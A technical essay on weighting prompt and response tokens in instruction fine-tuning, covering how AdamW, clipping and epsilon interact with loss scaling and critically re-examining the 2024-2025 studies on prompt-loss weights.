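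Here α is the learning rate, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for the averages starting at zero. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant c multiplies every gradient and m by c, and v by c². The square root of v is therefore also multiplied by c, so the factor cancels if ε is 0. Adam then takes the same steps as before, whereas plain gradient descent would take steps c times as large.

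AdamW keeps this property. It differs from Adam in how it applies weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. In the older approach, the decay term is part of the gradient, so scaling the loss changes the balance between the data and the decay. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, moved the decay outside the fraction, where a factor on the loss doesn't affect it.

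Only relative weights therefore matter. Weights of 1.0 and 0.5 produce the same model as weights of 2.0 and 1.0, and giving every example a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as using no weights. With large, well-mixed batches, dividing the loss by total weight also has nearly the same effect as dividing it by token count, because the ratio of the two hardly changes from batch to batch.

Adam cancels a factor on the loss only if the factor stays the same throughout training, as *Unit Scaling* (2023) states explicitly. If a single batch contains mostly low-weight examples, its small gradient contributes less to m, but v barely changes because it averages over many earlier steps. The low weights then have roughly their intended effect. If the developer puts all the low-weight examples in one long phase, v shrinks to match and the steps return to nearly full size. This takes on the order of 1,000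 steps with Kingma and Ba's default β₂ of 0.999, but only a few dozen with the value of 0.95 that many language models use.

The cancellation also happens separately for each parameter. Some parameters, such as the input embedding of a rare word found only in poor examples, receive gradients only from those examples. The low weight is then a constant factor in their gradients, and AdamW removes it.

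### Clipping and the stabilising constant

Gradient clipping is one exception to this invariance, because multiplying the loss by a constant changes which batches the software clips and by how much. Before the optimiser step, the software measures the norm (length) of the gradient over all parameters and, if it exceeds a threshold, commonly 1.0, scales the gradient down to that threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, the software reduces a gradient of norm 3 to norm 1. If the developer first multiplies the loss by 0.25, the norm is 0.75 and the software doesn't clip the gradient. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026), a study of image models, found that the scale of the loss differed 30-fold across its datasets, so a clipping threshold that suited one could slow training or fail to prevent a collapse on another.

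How much this matters depends on how often clipping happens. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), the record of a pretraining run with a threshold of 1.0, clipping affected only 0.16% of steps after warm-up. But summing the loss over thousands of tokens gives a far larger gradient than averaging it, so the same threshold may clip every batch. If it did, every batch would contribute a gradient of the same norm. A batch of low-weight examples would then count as much as any other, and the weights would matter only within a batch. Under Adam, the threshold's exact value would also no longer matter. *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020) derives this for a method that clips each example's gradient separately.

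The constant ε is the other exception. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) notes that ε dominates the denominator when gradients fall below it. If a parameter's gradient stays near 10⁻⁶, halving the loss shortens the step by about 1% with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. With an ε of 10⁻⁵, it shortens the step by 48%, almost as much as in plain gradient descent. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that some popular training codebases use 10⁻⁵ by default, and that its model learned faster early in pretraining with ε lowered to 10⁻⁸. The effect is probably small at ordinary settings. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) found that pretraining results were similar for values from 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹⁵.

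### What a paper has to report

To interpret an example weight, a reader needs to know the effective share it produced. Calculating that share requires the weights, the number of examples at each weight and their response lengths. The paper also has to state the denominator and whether the software applies it to an example, a packed row, a mini-batch, a device or the whole batch. If the division isn't over the whole batch, the reader also needs the number of devices and accumulation steps. The reader needs the library version to check for known errors, and the optimiser's β₂ and ε, the clipping threshold and the fraction of steps clipped to judge how far the invariance holds.

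Developers could also report each quality group's effective share of the total weight. The averaged loss is linear in the token losses, so they can set the loss to 1 on every token in one group and 0 on all others, run the batch through their averaging code, and divide the result by the value they get when every token's loss is 1. This would reveal any weight that the averaging cancels.

Published descriptions often omit details needed to work out how much weight each example actually received. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss as a weighted sum over response tokens, with no denominator and a quality weight of up to 1 for each example. Training combines packing, device batches of size one, clipping at 1.0 and a learning rate that varies with the number of tokens in the batch. The report doesn't state how the software averages the loss within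 a packed row or across devices, so a reader can't tell what share of the total weight an example with a quality weight of 0.5 received.

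## When loss on the prompt helps: short answers and small datasets

Loss on the prompt can affect a model's answers only because the model predicts prompts and responses with the same parameters and because training is limited. Any benefit should therefore be easiest to find when the responses provide little training signal, either because they are short or because there are few of them. Two studies from 2024 tested such cases, and both found that some loss on the prompt helped. Their models are now several generations old, and an unusual feature of the first study's short-answer data may explain much of its result.

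### Early tests and OpenAI's withdrawn setting

An earlier comparison favoured masking the prompt. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a memory-saving way to fine-tune large models, includes a small experiment with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model and up to 52,000 examples from each of four datasets. The model averaged 38.6 on MMLU with loss on the response alone and 37.5 with loss on the prompt and response. Response-only loss scored higher for all four datasets, by 0.8 to 1.8 points.

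These differences are small compared with others in the same paper. In another experiment on one of the four datasets, the MMLU score was 38.1 after one pass over the data, 42.2 after two and 38.1 after three. The agreement between the four datasets is still some evidence, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and the experiment did not measure the effect on chat quality. *QLoRA* also trained models on conversations from the OpenAssistant project, with loss on both the users' messages and the responses.

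At the time, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers choose a value between these extremes through a setting called prompt_loss_weight. Its default was 0.01, according to Mathew Huerta-Enochian and Seung Yong Ko in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*. OpenAI's documentation said that the setting "can add a stabilizing effect to training when completions are short" and suggested lowering it for very long prompts. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no study that had checked this. In the few published uses they found, one team got its best results with a weight of 0, while another preferred 0.5 to 0.1.

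OpenAI removed the setting in January 2024 without giving a reason. Its *Create fine-tuning job* documentation now lists only batch size, learning rate multiplier and number of passes over the data as hyperparameters. Developers can still switch off training on individual messages, but the weight must be 0 or 1, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, so anyone who wants a fractional weight has to train an open model. Even the 0-or-1 option will end for most purposes on 6 January 2027, when the self-serve platform stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

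### Ten weights on three versions of Alpaca

Huerta-Enochian and Ko trained LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B on three versions of Alpaca, using ten prompt loss weights from 0 to 1, most of them close to 0. They evaluated all sixty models on thirteen benchmarks. The original Alpaca data has a generation ratio of 3.27, and a cleaned version with longer answers has a ratio of 7.83. The third version, AlpacaDataShort, has a ratio of 0.08, with responses averaging 15 tokens and prompts averaging 179.

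The weight had a statistically significant effect only on the short version, where the best value depended on the benchmark.

| Benchmarks | Effect of raising the weight from 0 to 1 | Best weight | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge, PIQA, WinoGrande (multiple choice); TruthfulQA with written answers | Scores rise, then fall | 0.01 to 0.1 | Under 2 points |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 and PandaLM (long answers rated by a language model) | Scores rise, then level off | Near 1 | About 20 points |
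| TruthfulQA as multiple choice | Scores rise, then level off | Near 1 | Under 2 points |
| Six translation tests | No clear pattern | None | Unclear |

On the seven benchmarks with a clear pattern, masking the prompt completely almost always gave the worst score.

To estimate a single best weight, Huerta-Enochian and Ko rescaled each benchmark so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1, then fitted a quadratic curve. They first raised each weight λ to the power 0.301, which spreads out the values near 0 and maps 0.1 to 0.5. The fitted curve is

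$$\text{score}=-4.284\,(\lambda^{0.301}-0.652)^2+0.781$$

The regression curve peaks at λ ≈ 0.24, where λ^0.301 = 0.652. Its height is −1.04 at λ = 0 (masking) and 0.26 at λ = 1 (full loss on the prompt). The regression uses its own scale, so these heights can fall outside 0 to 1. Full loss on the prompt therefore did worse than the best fraction but much better than masking.

The 0.24 figure is a compromise between two groups of benchmarks, one that did best with weights at or below 0.1 and another that did best with weights near 1. The rescaling also gave a change of less than two points as much influence as a change of twenty. Based on these results, a developer who needs long answers would choose a weight near 1, and one who needs multiple-choice accuracy would choose 0.1 or less.

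When responses are this short, even a small weight on prompt tokens can give the prompt most of the loss. With the average lengths in AlpacaDataShort, the prompt's effective share is 11% at a weight of 0.01, 55% at 0.1 and 75% at 0.24.

For the two versions with longer answers, the regression did not converge properly and showed no significant effect. Huerta-Enochian and Ko conclude that developers can safely ignore the prompt-loss weight for such data. A failed fit is weak evidence that there is no effect, but any effect is likely to be small because prompts make up only 23% of the tokens in the original Alpaca data and 11% in the cleaned version. Even a weight of 1 leaves most of the loss on the responses.

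All the runs used one random seed because initial experiments had shown little variation. A single seed is weak evidence for a difference of one or two points on one benchmark. A smooth curve over ten weights or a change of twenty points is harder to attribute to chance.

### Stability, memorisation and rival regularisers

Huerta-Enochian and Ko then looked for the cause of the effect, starting with OpenAI's explanation that loss on the prompt stabilizes training. They measured how much the training loss fluctuated within windows of five steps. Raising the prompt loss weight from 0 to a small value made the loss fluctuate more, and the fluctuation was lowest at a weight of 1. Several benchmark scores improved over the range of weights where the loss fluctuated most, which counts against stability as the cause. However, the fluctuations are hard to compare across weights because changing the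 weight also changes which tokens make up the loss.

They also measured how far training moved the parameters from their pretrained values. Models trained with small non-zero prompt-loss weights stayed closest to the pretrained model, while those trained with weights below 0.0005 or above 0.1 moved much further. This could explain why scores on the multiple-choice benchmarks were highest with weights between 0.01 and 0.1, if those benchmarks mostly test knowledge from pretraining. It cannot explain the fitted optimum of 0.24, which is above that range.

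The memorisation test compared the models' outputs on 10,000 training prompts with the training responses, using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. Models trained with prompt-loss weights up to about 0.1 scored close to 80, so they had memorised most of the responses. The overlap fell as the weight rose further, and answers to new questions tended to become longer.

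Huerta-Enochian and Ko propose that small prompt loss weights keep the model close to its pretrained state, while large ones reduce overfitting, in which a model fits the training examples so closely that it performs worse on new ones. This explanation fits the measurements, but the experiment varied only the prompt loss weight, so it cannot show that either effect caused the benchmark gains.

If prompt loss works by limiting overfitting, a regulariser (a standard method for limiting overfitting) might work as well. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tried four: weight decay, a penalty on distance from the pretrained parameters, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty). They combined each with prompt loss weights of 0 and 1. Fractional prompt loss scored higher on the rescaled average than the best alternative,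 with 0.855 against 0.812 on LLaMA and 0.894 against 0.837 on Llama 2.

On the plain average of the benchmark scores, however, prompt loss was slightly below the best alternative, with 0.506 against 0.507 on LLaMA and 0.537 against 0.541 on Llama 2. Its apparent advantage comes from the rescaling, which magnifies small differences on the multiple-choice tests. Some of the alternatives also did slightly better on long answers. Huerta-Enochian and Ko prefer the rescaled average because a few benchmarks with large changes dominate the plain one. That is reasonable for finding common trends, but the comparison does not establish that prompt loss has an effect that other regularisers lack.

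### Answers inside the prompts

The most serious difficulty is how Huerta-Enochian and Ko made the short dataset. Whenever a response was longer than its prompt, they swapped the two, a procedure they call prompt inversion. One original example asks who the president of South Korea is, and the response explains in 34 words that the office changes hands every five years and that an internet search would give the name. In the inverted example, the prompt asks the model to predict which question produced that text, and the response is the original question.

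Most prompts in AlpacaDataShort therefore contain an assistant's answer. Response-only loss trains the model mainly to write users' questions, with little training in answering them. Loss on the prompt adds training on the answers. AlpacaEval and PandaLM test how well the model answers users, so a gain of twenty points is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how loss on ordinary prompts affects performance.

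In these prompts, each answer follows a fixed instruction to guess the question, rather than the question itself. This resembles Response Tuning, in which An and colleagues trained models on responses with no instruction and obtained usable assistants. Loss on inverted prompts may work similarly, by teaching the model what an assistant's answer looks like. This would also explain why answers grew longer as the weight rose.

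In most real datasets with short responses, the prompt is an article to summarise, a review to classify or a passage with a question about it. Loss on those tokens trains the model to write articles and reviews. Results on AlpacaDataShort cannot settle whether this training helps.

In follow-up experiments, Huerta-Enochian and Ko repeated the test with two other datasets, UltraFeedback and Dolly, and added Llama 3 8B. On inverted versions of the datasets, with generation ratios of 0.18 and 0.16, scores rose and then fell as the weight increased, as they had on AlpacaDataShort. On the original versions, with ratios of 1.77 and 0.83, the relationship was weaker, and scores generally rose with the weight. The original versions keep prompts and responses in their usual places, so this result suggests that inversion is not the whole explanation. But their responses are about as long as the prompts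 or longer, so these datasets do not test very short answers.

### Instruction Modelling

Shi and colleagues tested ordinary prompts in the other 2024 study. Their method, Instruction Modelling, applies full loss to both the prompt and the response. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets. For three of these, whose names begin with "Less", an automatic method picked examples from larger collections for their usefulness on a particular benchmark. For another three, called Alpagasus, a language model chose the better examples from Alpaca or Dolly. The last, LIMA, has about 1,000 carefully curated examples.

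The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 1.0, the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

| Dataset | Examples | Generation ratio | Response-only loss | Loss on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 0.04 | 4.42 | 9.78 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 0.17 | 5.12 | 10.10 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 0.31 | 36.20 | 44.15 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 1.55 | 13.42 | 15.11 |
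| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 1.76 | 16.29 | 19.52 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 3.37 | 21.54 | 30.77 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 10.61 | 33.06 | 32.94 |

Training with loss on the prompt roughly doubled the win rate on the two datasets with the shortest responses and made no difference on LIMA, where responses are longest relative to the prompts. The doubled scores are still very low, whereas Meta's chat version of the same model scored 79.04. Models trained on these two datasets were therefore poor assistants with either loss.

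On 18 conventional benchmarks, loss on both the prompt and the response raised the average score for every dataset, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. But six of the seven models trained this way still scored below the untuned base model's average of 49.32, so most of the gain came from losing less of the base model's existing ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, five scores rose and two fell. The general pattern also held for other models of the time, including Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2B.

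#### Length and dataset size

Shi and colleagues found that prompt loss helps most when prompts are long and responses are short, and when there are few training examples. To test the effect of length, they compared 13 datasets and made three further sets of 3,000 examples whose prompts were about 5, 10 and 15 times as long as their responses. Gains on AlpacaEval tended to be larger when prompts were long relative to responses.

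The pattern has exceptions. Alpagasus Dolly 9k had the largest absolute gain in the table even though its responses are more than three times as long as its prompts. The paper also describes Code Alpaca as having lengthy instructions and brief outputs, but in the paper's own statistics the instructions average 22 tokens and the outputs 27.

To test the effect of dataset size, Shi and colleagues drew between 1,000 and 35,000 examples from Tülu-v2, keeping the prompts about ten times as long as the responses. The benefit of prompt loss grew as the number of examples fell. But every set had short responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether size matters by itself. The LIMA result suggests that it doesn't, since LIMA was the smallest dataset in the main experiment and had no gain on AlpacaEval.

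### The overfitting explanation

Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting. They compared models trained on LIMA with and without prompt loss, measuring the loss on response tokens alone. The model trained with prompt loss had a higher loss on the training responses (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on responses from Tülu-v2 (1.17 against 1.32). On all seven datasets, training with prompt loss also made the models' answers to training prompts overlap less with the training responses. With Less BBH ICL, for example, the BLEU score fell from 61.0 to 53.9.

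Reduced overfitting would produce this pattern. But the clearest loss figures come from LIMA, where prompt loss did not improve the AlpacaEval score. Fitting the training responses less closely is evidently not enough to improve the answers.

A simpler way to limit overfitting is to stop training earlier. Shi and colleagues compared the methods after different numbers of passes over the data, from two to ten. On Alpagasus Dolly 9k, prompt loss performed better at every number tested, so the number of passes alone does not explain its advantage there.

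They also tried adding a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the tuned model's predictions close to those of the base model:

$$L_{\text{KL}}=\sum_t\Bigl[-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. On LIMA, a strength of 1 brought the average on conventional benchmarks to 49.26, almost equal to the base model's 49.32. It also reduced the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of GPT-4, from 2.58 to 0.06. The model kept the base model's abilities but remained unable to act as an assistant. At strengths of 0.1 and 0.01, the model could still follow instructions, scoring 2.44 and 2.58 on AlpacaEval 2.0, but its conventional average stayed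 near 48.8. Prompt loss on the same data reached 49.60 on the conventional benchmarks and 2.47 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

The penalty therefore failed at the three strengths tested, though a strength in the wide range between 0.1 and 1 may offer a better compromise. NEFTune, a different regulariser that adds random noise to the model's input representations during training, raised the AlpacaEval 1.0 score on six of the seven datasets and beat prompt loss on two of them. Combining NEFTune with prompt loss often helped further, raising the score on Less Tydiqa from 10.10 to 23.41. If both methods work by reducing overfitting, prompt loss alone left plenty of room for improvement.

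Another possible explanation is how the loss was averaged. Shi and colleagues write the loss as a plain sum, but they trained with one example per device and gradient accumulation, probably before the October 2024 correction to common training libraries. If their software averaged the loss within each example, adding prompt tokens would also have changed the balance between responses. Suppose two examples have 200-token prompts, one with a 2-token response and the other with a 40-token response. With response-only loss averaged by example, each response gets half of the total response weight. With loss on every token, the short response gets 2/202 of its example's weight and the long one gets 40/240, so the long response has 94% of the total response weight. In a dataset of mostly tiny answers, this would favour the few long ones, which are closer to what AlpacaEval tests. Rerunning the experiment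 with the same denominator in both conditions would show whether this matters.

### Prompt quality

Shi and colleagues warn that their method relies on the quality and diversity of the prompts, and that ambiguous instructions may weaken it. They also warn that training on toxic instructions may produce undesirable outputs. With noisy data, the main drawback of removing the mask is that errors in the prompts become training targets too.

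Shi and colleagues ran another experiment that gives some indication of how much quality matters. They replaced the selected examples in four of their datasets with the same number of random examples from the same sources, which presumably included more flawed ones. Prompt loss still raised the average on conventional benchmarks in all four, but the gain shrank from 2.2 to 0.9 points for the Alpaca data and from about 2.4 to between 0.7 and 0.9 for the two Dolly sets. It hardly changed for the fourth. The gains may have shrunk because the prompts were worse. Another possible reason is that response-only loss did better on the random examples in those three cases, which left less for prompt loss to improve. The experiment also changed prompts and responses together, so it cannot isolate the effect of bad prompts. A more direct test would be to corrupt only the prompts, as Alajrami and colleagues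 did, and train with and without prompt loss.

### Evidence from later models

There is little evidence from newer models. Chapter 5 of Shi's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, presents the Instruction Modelling study again, so it is not a replication. Chatterjee and colleagues ran a separate test in 2025 and found that a low-to-moderate prompt weight usually worked better than masking the prompt.

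*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues, 2025) cites both 2024 studies as the reason for comparing fine-tuning with and without a mask on the prompt. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both ways on 30,000 synthetic mathematics problems in nine languages. On a test in seven languages, the model averaged 39.4% without the mask and 38.7% with it. On the five African languages alone, it averaged 31.8% without the mask and 29.7% with it.

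Ogundepo and colleagues conclude that masking worsened performance and suggest that predicting prompts helps a model learn languages that were rare in its pretraining. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Masking scored higher in four of the seven languages, including Igbo and Hausa, and most of the difference came from Yoruba, where the model scored 25.6% without the mask and 19.6% with it. The test has 250 questions per language, so the overall gap is about 12 answers out of 1,750, and each method was run only once.

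When Ogundepo and colleagues checked 100 of their synthetic prompts by hand, they found unnatural phrasing, wrong words and problems that lacked a question. Training the model to predict such text did no visible harm to its average score. But the test measures only whether the final answer is correct, so it would not detect whether the model had begun to write clumsy Yoruba.

Masking the prompt is still common. Cohere's report on *Command A* (2025) describes doing so and, in some settings, limiting drift by mixing in pretraining data or penalising distance from the pretrained parameters. Roitman still recommended masking in 2026, arguing that prompt loss wastes training signal and can make a model memorise prompts. Both 2024 studies found less memorisation of responses with enough prompt loss, but neither measured memorisation of prompts, which would matter if users' messages contained private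 information.

Some developers train on every token for another reason. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) does so in some runs so that the fine-tuned model can also estimate how likely an input text is.

Training on short answers still causes problems for newer models. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 9,600 factual questions and answers from each of two subject areas. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models had averaged about 340 on general instructions. After fine-tuning, the models gave terse replies to other requests too. One model, asked for a letter in lower case urging a friend to vote, wrote a single sentence and did not keep to lower case. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the share of answers that were not in a readable format rose from 6% to 45%.

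The 2024 results favor loss on the prompt under these conditions, but it may not help much with this problem. The longer answers that Huerta-Enochian and Ko observed came from a dataset with long answers inside its prompts, and Shi and colleagues found that prompt loss on ordinary prompts did not consistently lengthen a model's output. A short factual question contains no example of a good letter for the model to learn from. *InstructReplay* instead mixes assistant turns back into the training data, so that the model keeps training on the kind of answer it would otherwise stop giving.

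## Fractional weights on prompt and response, and why the studies disagree

Both 2024 studies gave response tokens full weight and changed only the weight on the prompt. In 2025, Chatterjee and colleagues varied both weights in a much larger experiment. They concluded that ordinary response-only loss is never the best choice and that longer responses call for more weight on the prompt. The finding on length appears to contradict the 2024 results. The 2025 scores support the narrower conclusion that prompt loss greatly improved a few models on one benchmark and otherwise made little consistent difference.

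### Weighted Instruction Tuning

The method, Weighted Instruction Tuning, has one weight for prompt tokens, λp, and another for response tokens, λr. With ℓ as the loss on one token, u as the prompt and y as the response, the loss is

$$L_{\text{WIT}}=\frac{\lambda_p\sum_i\sum_{t\in u_i}\ell_{i,t}+\lambda_r\sum_i\sum_{t\in y_i}\ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i\bigl(\mathbb{1}[\lambda_p\neq 0]\,|u_i|+\mathbb{1}[\lambda_r\neq 0]\,|y_i|\bigr)}$$

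The denominator is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. Response-only loss is the setting (λp, λr) = (0, 1), and full loss is (1, 1).

Chatterjee and colleagues tried the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for both the prompt weight and the response weight. Leaving out (0, 0), this gives 35 settings. They trained five base models, with one to eight billion parameters, on each of three datasets. With one run per setting, this produced 525 models. They trained for five passes over LIMA (about 1,000 examples), two over Alpaca-Cleaned (52,000) and one over 150,000 examples from Tülu-v2. They then averaged each model's scores on MMLU, IFEval, AlpacaEval 1.0, MT-Bench (multiplied by ten) and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

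For each model and dataset, they compared the best of the 35 settings with response-only loss. The table gives the relative gains, recalculated from the printed scores, with that setting's weights (λp, λr) in brackets.

| Model | Tülu-v2 | Alpaca-Cleaned | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.52% (0.6, 1) | 14.81% (1, 1) | 0.45% (0, 0.4) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.61% (0.2, 0.8) | 4.14% (0.2, 0.4) | 2.15% (0, 0.6) |
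| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58% (0, 0.4) | 0.62% (0, 0.8) | 1.56% (0, 0.8) |
| Mistral-7B | 1.57% (0, 0.4) | 20.25% (0.6, 0.4) | 1.30% (0, 0.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.88% (0.6, 0.8) | 13.84% (1, 0.6) | 11.13% (1, 0.4) |

Chatterjee and colleagues' main result is an average gain of 6.55%. That average includes an error for Gemma-2-2B on Alpaca-Cleaned, where a rise from 48.85 to 50.87 is listed as 1.04% instead of 4.14%. The error remains in the journal version. Correcting it raises the average to 6.76%, but six large gains account for most of that, and the median is only 2.6%.

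The printed averages are also 25% too high because they equal the sum of the five benchmark scores divided by four. This doesn't change the relative gains, but it inflates differences in points.

### Whether response-only loss is ever best

In seven of the fifteen cases, the winning setting has a prompt weight of 0, which makes it response-only loss multiplied by 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The claim that response-only loss never wins is therefore true only for a response weight of exactly 1. Because AdamW cancels a constant factor on the loss, these settings should train almost the same model as the baseline, so their gains of 0.45% to 2.15% are not evidence about the effect of prompt loss.

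Chatterjee and colleagues don't name their optimiser, but their results fit AdamW or a similar optimiser. With the prompt masked, Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca-Cleaned scored between 1.391 and 1.396 on a measure of prompt sensitivity at all five response weights, while the untuned model scored 0.661. Under plain gradient descent, a weight of 0.2 would have made every step a fifth as long as a weight of 1 and would probably have left the model closer to its untuned state.

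Scaled copies of the same loss can therefore serve as rough repeat runs, though not exact ones, because gradient clipping can make the scale affect training. Within each combination of model and dataset, the benchmark averages of the five response-only settings differ by a median of 1.5 points on the printed scale, and their median standard deviation is about 0.6.

This is enough to produce many of the gains. If 35 settings were equally good and differed only by normally distributed noise, the best would beat one chosen in advance by about 2.1 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 0.6, that is about 1.2 points, which is also the median of the fifteen reported gains. It would also be unsurprising for the baseline never to win. If every setting had a 1 in 35 chance of coming first, the baseline would miss first place in all fifteen cases about 65% of the time.

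The same problem affects the counts behind the recommended weights. The best prompt weight was above 0 in 43 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, which Chatterjee and colleagues take as strong evidence against ignoring the prompt. But masking the prompt was best in the other 32 (43%), although only 14% of the settings masked it. The researchers also report that a response weight between 0.4 and 1 was best in 73% of cases, but such weights make up 69% of the grid.

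A developer has to choose weights before seeing the test scores, so a fairer comparison uses the same weights for every model and dataset. Weights of 0.4 on the prompt and 0.8 on the response are within both recommended ranges. They did better than response-only loss in eight of the fifteen cases and worse in seven, with a mean gain of 1.4% and a median gain of 0.6%. Weights of 0.2 on the prompt and 1 on the response did better in nine cases and worse in six, with a mean gain of 1.8% and a median gain of 0.4%.

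### The large gains

Noise in the baseline explains one of the six large gains. For Llama-3-8B on LIMA, response-only loss scored 45.48 with a response weight of 1 and 49.91 with a weight of 0.4. The best weighting's gain is 11.13% over the first score but only 1.3% over the second.

The gain for Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca-Cleaned is also doubtful. The winning weights, (1, 1), gave an average score of 32.48, while the same loss at (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.8) gave averages between 28.5 and 29.1. On IFEval, the winner scored 27.5 and the other four scored between 7.9 and 8.6. An unusual run or a mix-up of models seems more likely than a benefit that appears only when both weights reach 1.

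The other four are harder to dismiss because many neighbouring settings also did well. Most of the improvement comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

| Model and dataset | IFEval, untuned | IFEval, response-only | IFEval, winning weights | Mean change on the other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Tülu-v2 | 18.7 | 4.8 | 24.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Tülu-v2 | 21.8 | 8.2 | 35.1 | +1.9 |
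| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca-Cleaned | 21.8 | 7.8 | 25.1 | +2.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca-Cleaned | 31.1 | 9.0 | 36.5 | +3.9 |

In all four cases, response-only training reduced the IFEval score to less than half that of the untuned model, and including some loss on the prompt prevented this drop. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that response-only training harms comprehension of instructions. But the response-only Llama-3-8B trained on Tülu-v2 beat the untuned model on MMLU, and a language-model judge preferred 52% of its AlpacaEval answers to those of text-davinci-003. A model that had trouble understanding instructions would be unlikely to achieve either result.

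The effect also depends on the dataset. After training on LIMA, the response-only Llama-3-8B scored 38.6 on IFEval, and adding prompt loss while keeping full weight on the response changed the score by less than two points in either direction. Reading the failed answers from the other datasets would show whether the models ignored the constraints or failed for a simpler reason, such as a fault in the template or in how the answers ended. Until someone reads them, the four large gains are evidence that prompt loss can prevent a particular failure, but only weak evidence that it improves instruction tuning in general.

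### Training on prompts alone

The grid includes five prompt-only settings, which put no loss on responses. For Llama-3-8B trained on Tülu-v2, they averaged between 52.2 and 53.3, only slightly below response-only loss at 54.1. But the models differed widely on individual benchmarks. The prompt-only models scored 32 to 35 on IFEval, compared with 8 for the response-only model, but won only 20% to 24% of AlpacaEval comparisons.

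After tuning on prompts from Alpaca-Cleaned, the same model won less than 2% of those comparisons, down from 17% before any tuning. Tuning on prompts alone can evidently preserve or improve performance on checkable constraints, but it doesn't reliably produce an assistant.

### Sensitivity to wording

Chatterjee and colleagues also measured how much a model's behaviour changes when a prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning does not. They used variants of 5,000 Alpaca-Cleaned prompts, with changes such as spelling errors and rephrasing. Response-only loss produced the least sensitive model in one of fifteen cases. It often made models more sensitive than they were before tuning. For example, Llama-3-8B's sensitivity rose from 0.76 to 1.03 when it was trained on Tülu-v2, and to 1.68 when it was trained on LIMA instead.

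They conclude that a moderate response weight makes models more robust. That conclusion again rests on comparing the best of 35 settings with one. Many of the least sensitive models were also trained on prompts alone, and low sensitivity is of little use in a model that can't answer. With the response weight kept at 1, raising the prompt weight from 0 to 0.2 increased sensitivity in eight cases and reduced it in seven. On these figures, prompt loss is not a dependable defence against misspelled or badly worded requests.

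### Preference training afterwards

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. Chatterjee and colleagues applied one such method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), to all 525 models. When both were followed by DPO, the best setting beat response-only loss by 8.01% on average, with gains from 0% to 29.23%.

When they instead kept the weights that had performed best before DPO, the average gain was 2.44%. That is a better estimate of what a developer could expect, though they had also used the test benchmarks to choose those weights. The difference between the two figures suggests how much choosing the best weights after DPO can add to the reported gain.

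One of the largest gains cannot be due to prompt loss. Mistral-7B trained on LIMA and then with DPO scored 46.55 after response-only loss and 59.20 with the best weights, a relative gain of 27.18%. Those weights were 0 on the prompt and 0.2 on the response, so both models had trained with the prompt masked. DPO seems to have been unstable after training on LIMA, since it reduced the score of the response-only Llama-3-8B from 45.48 to 28.94.

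### The conflict over length

Two 2024 studies, *Instruction Fine-Tuning* and one by Shi and colleagues, found prompt loss most useful when responses were short. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the best prompt weight rises with the generation ratio (Spearman correlation 0.5).

Spearman's coefficient measures how well two rankings agree. Here it compares the three datasets ranked by generation ratio with the same datasets ranked by their average best prompt weight. With n items and no ties, it is

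$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Three items can be in six orders. One gives a coefficient of 1, two give 0.5, two give −0.5 and one gives −1. A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore as weak as this test can produce, and half of all random orders would give 0.5 or more.

The average best prompt weights were 0.20 for Tülu-v2, 0.35 for LIMA and 0.36 for Alpaca-Cleaned. Changing one of the last two by 0.02 could swap their ranks and raise the rank correlation coefficient to 1. With three datasets, even a coefficient of 1 has a one in six chance of arising at random.

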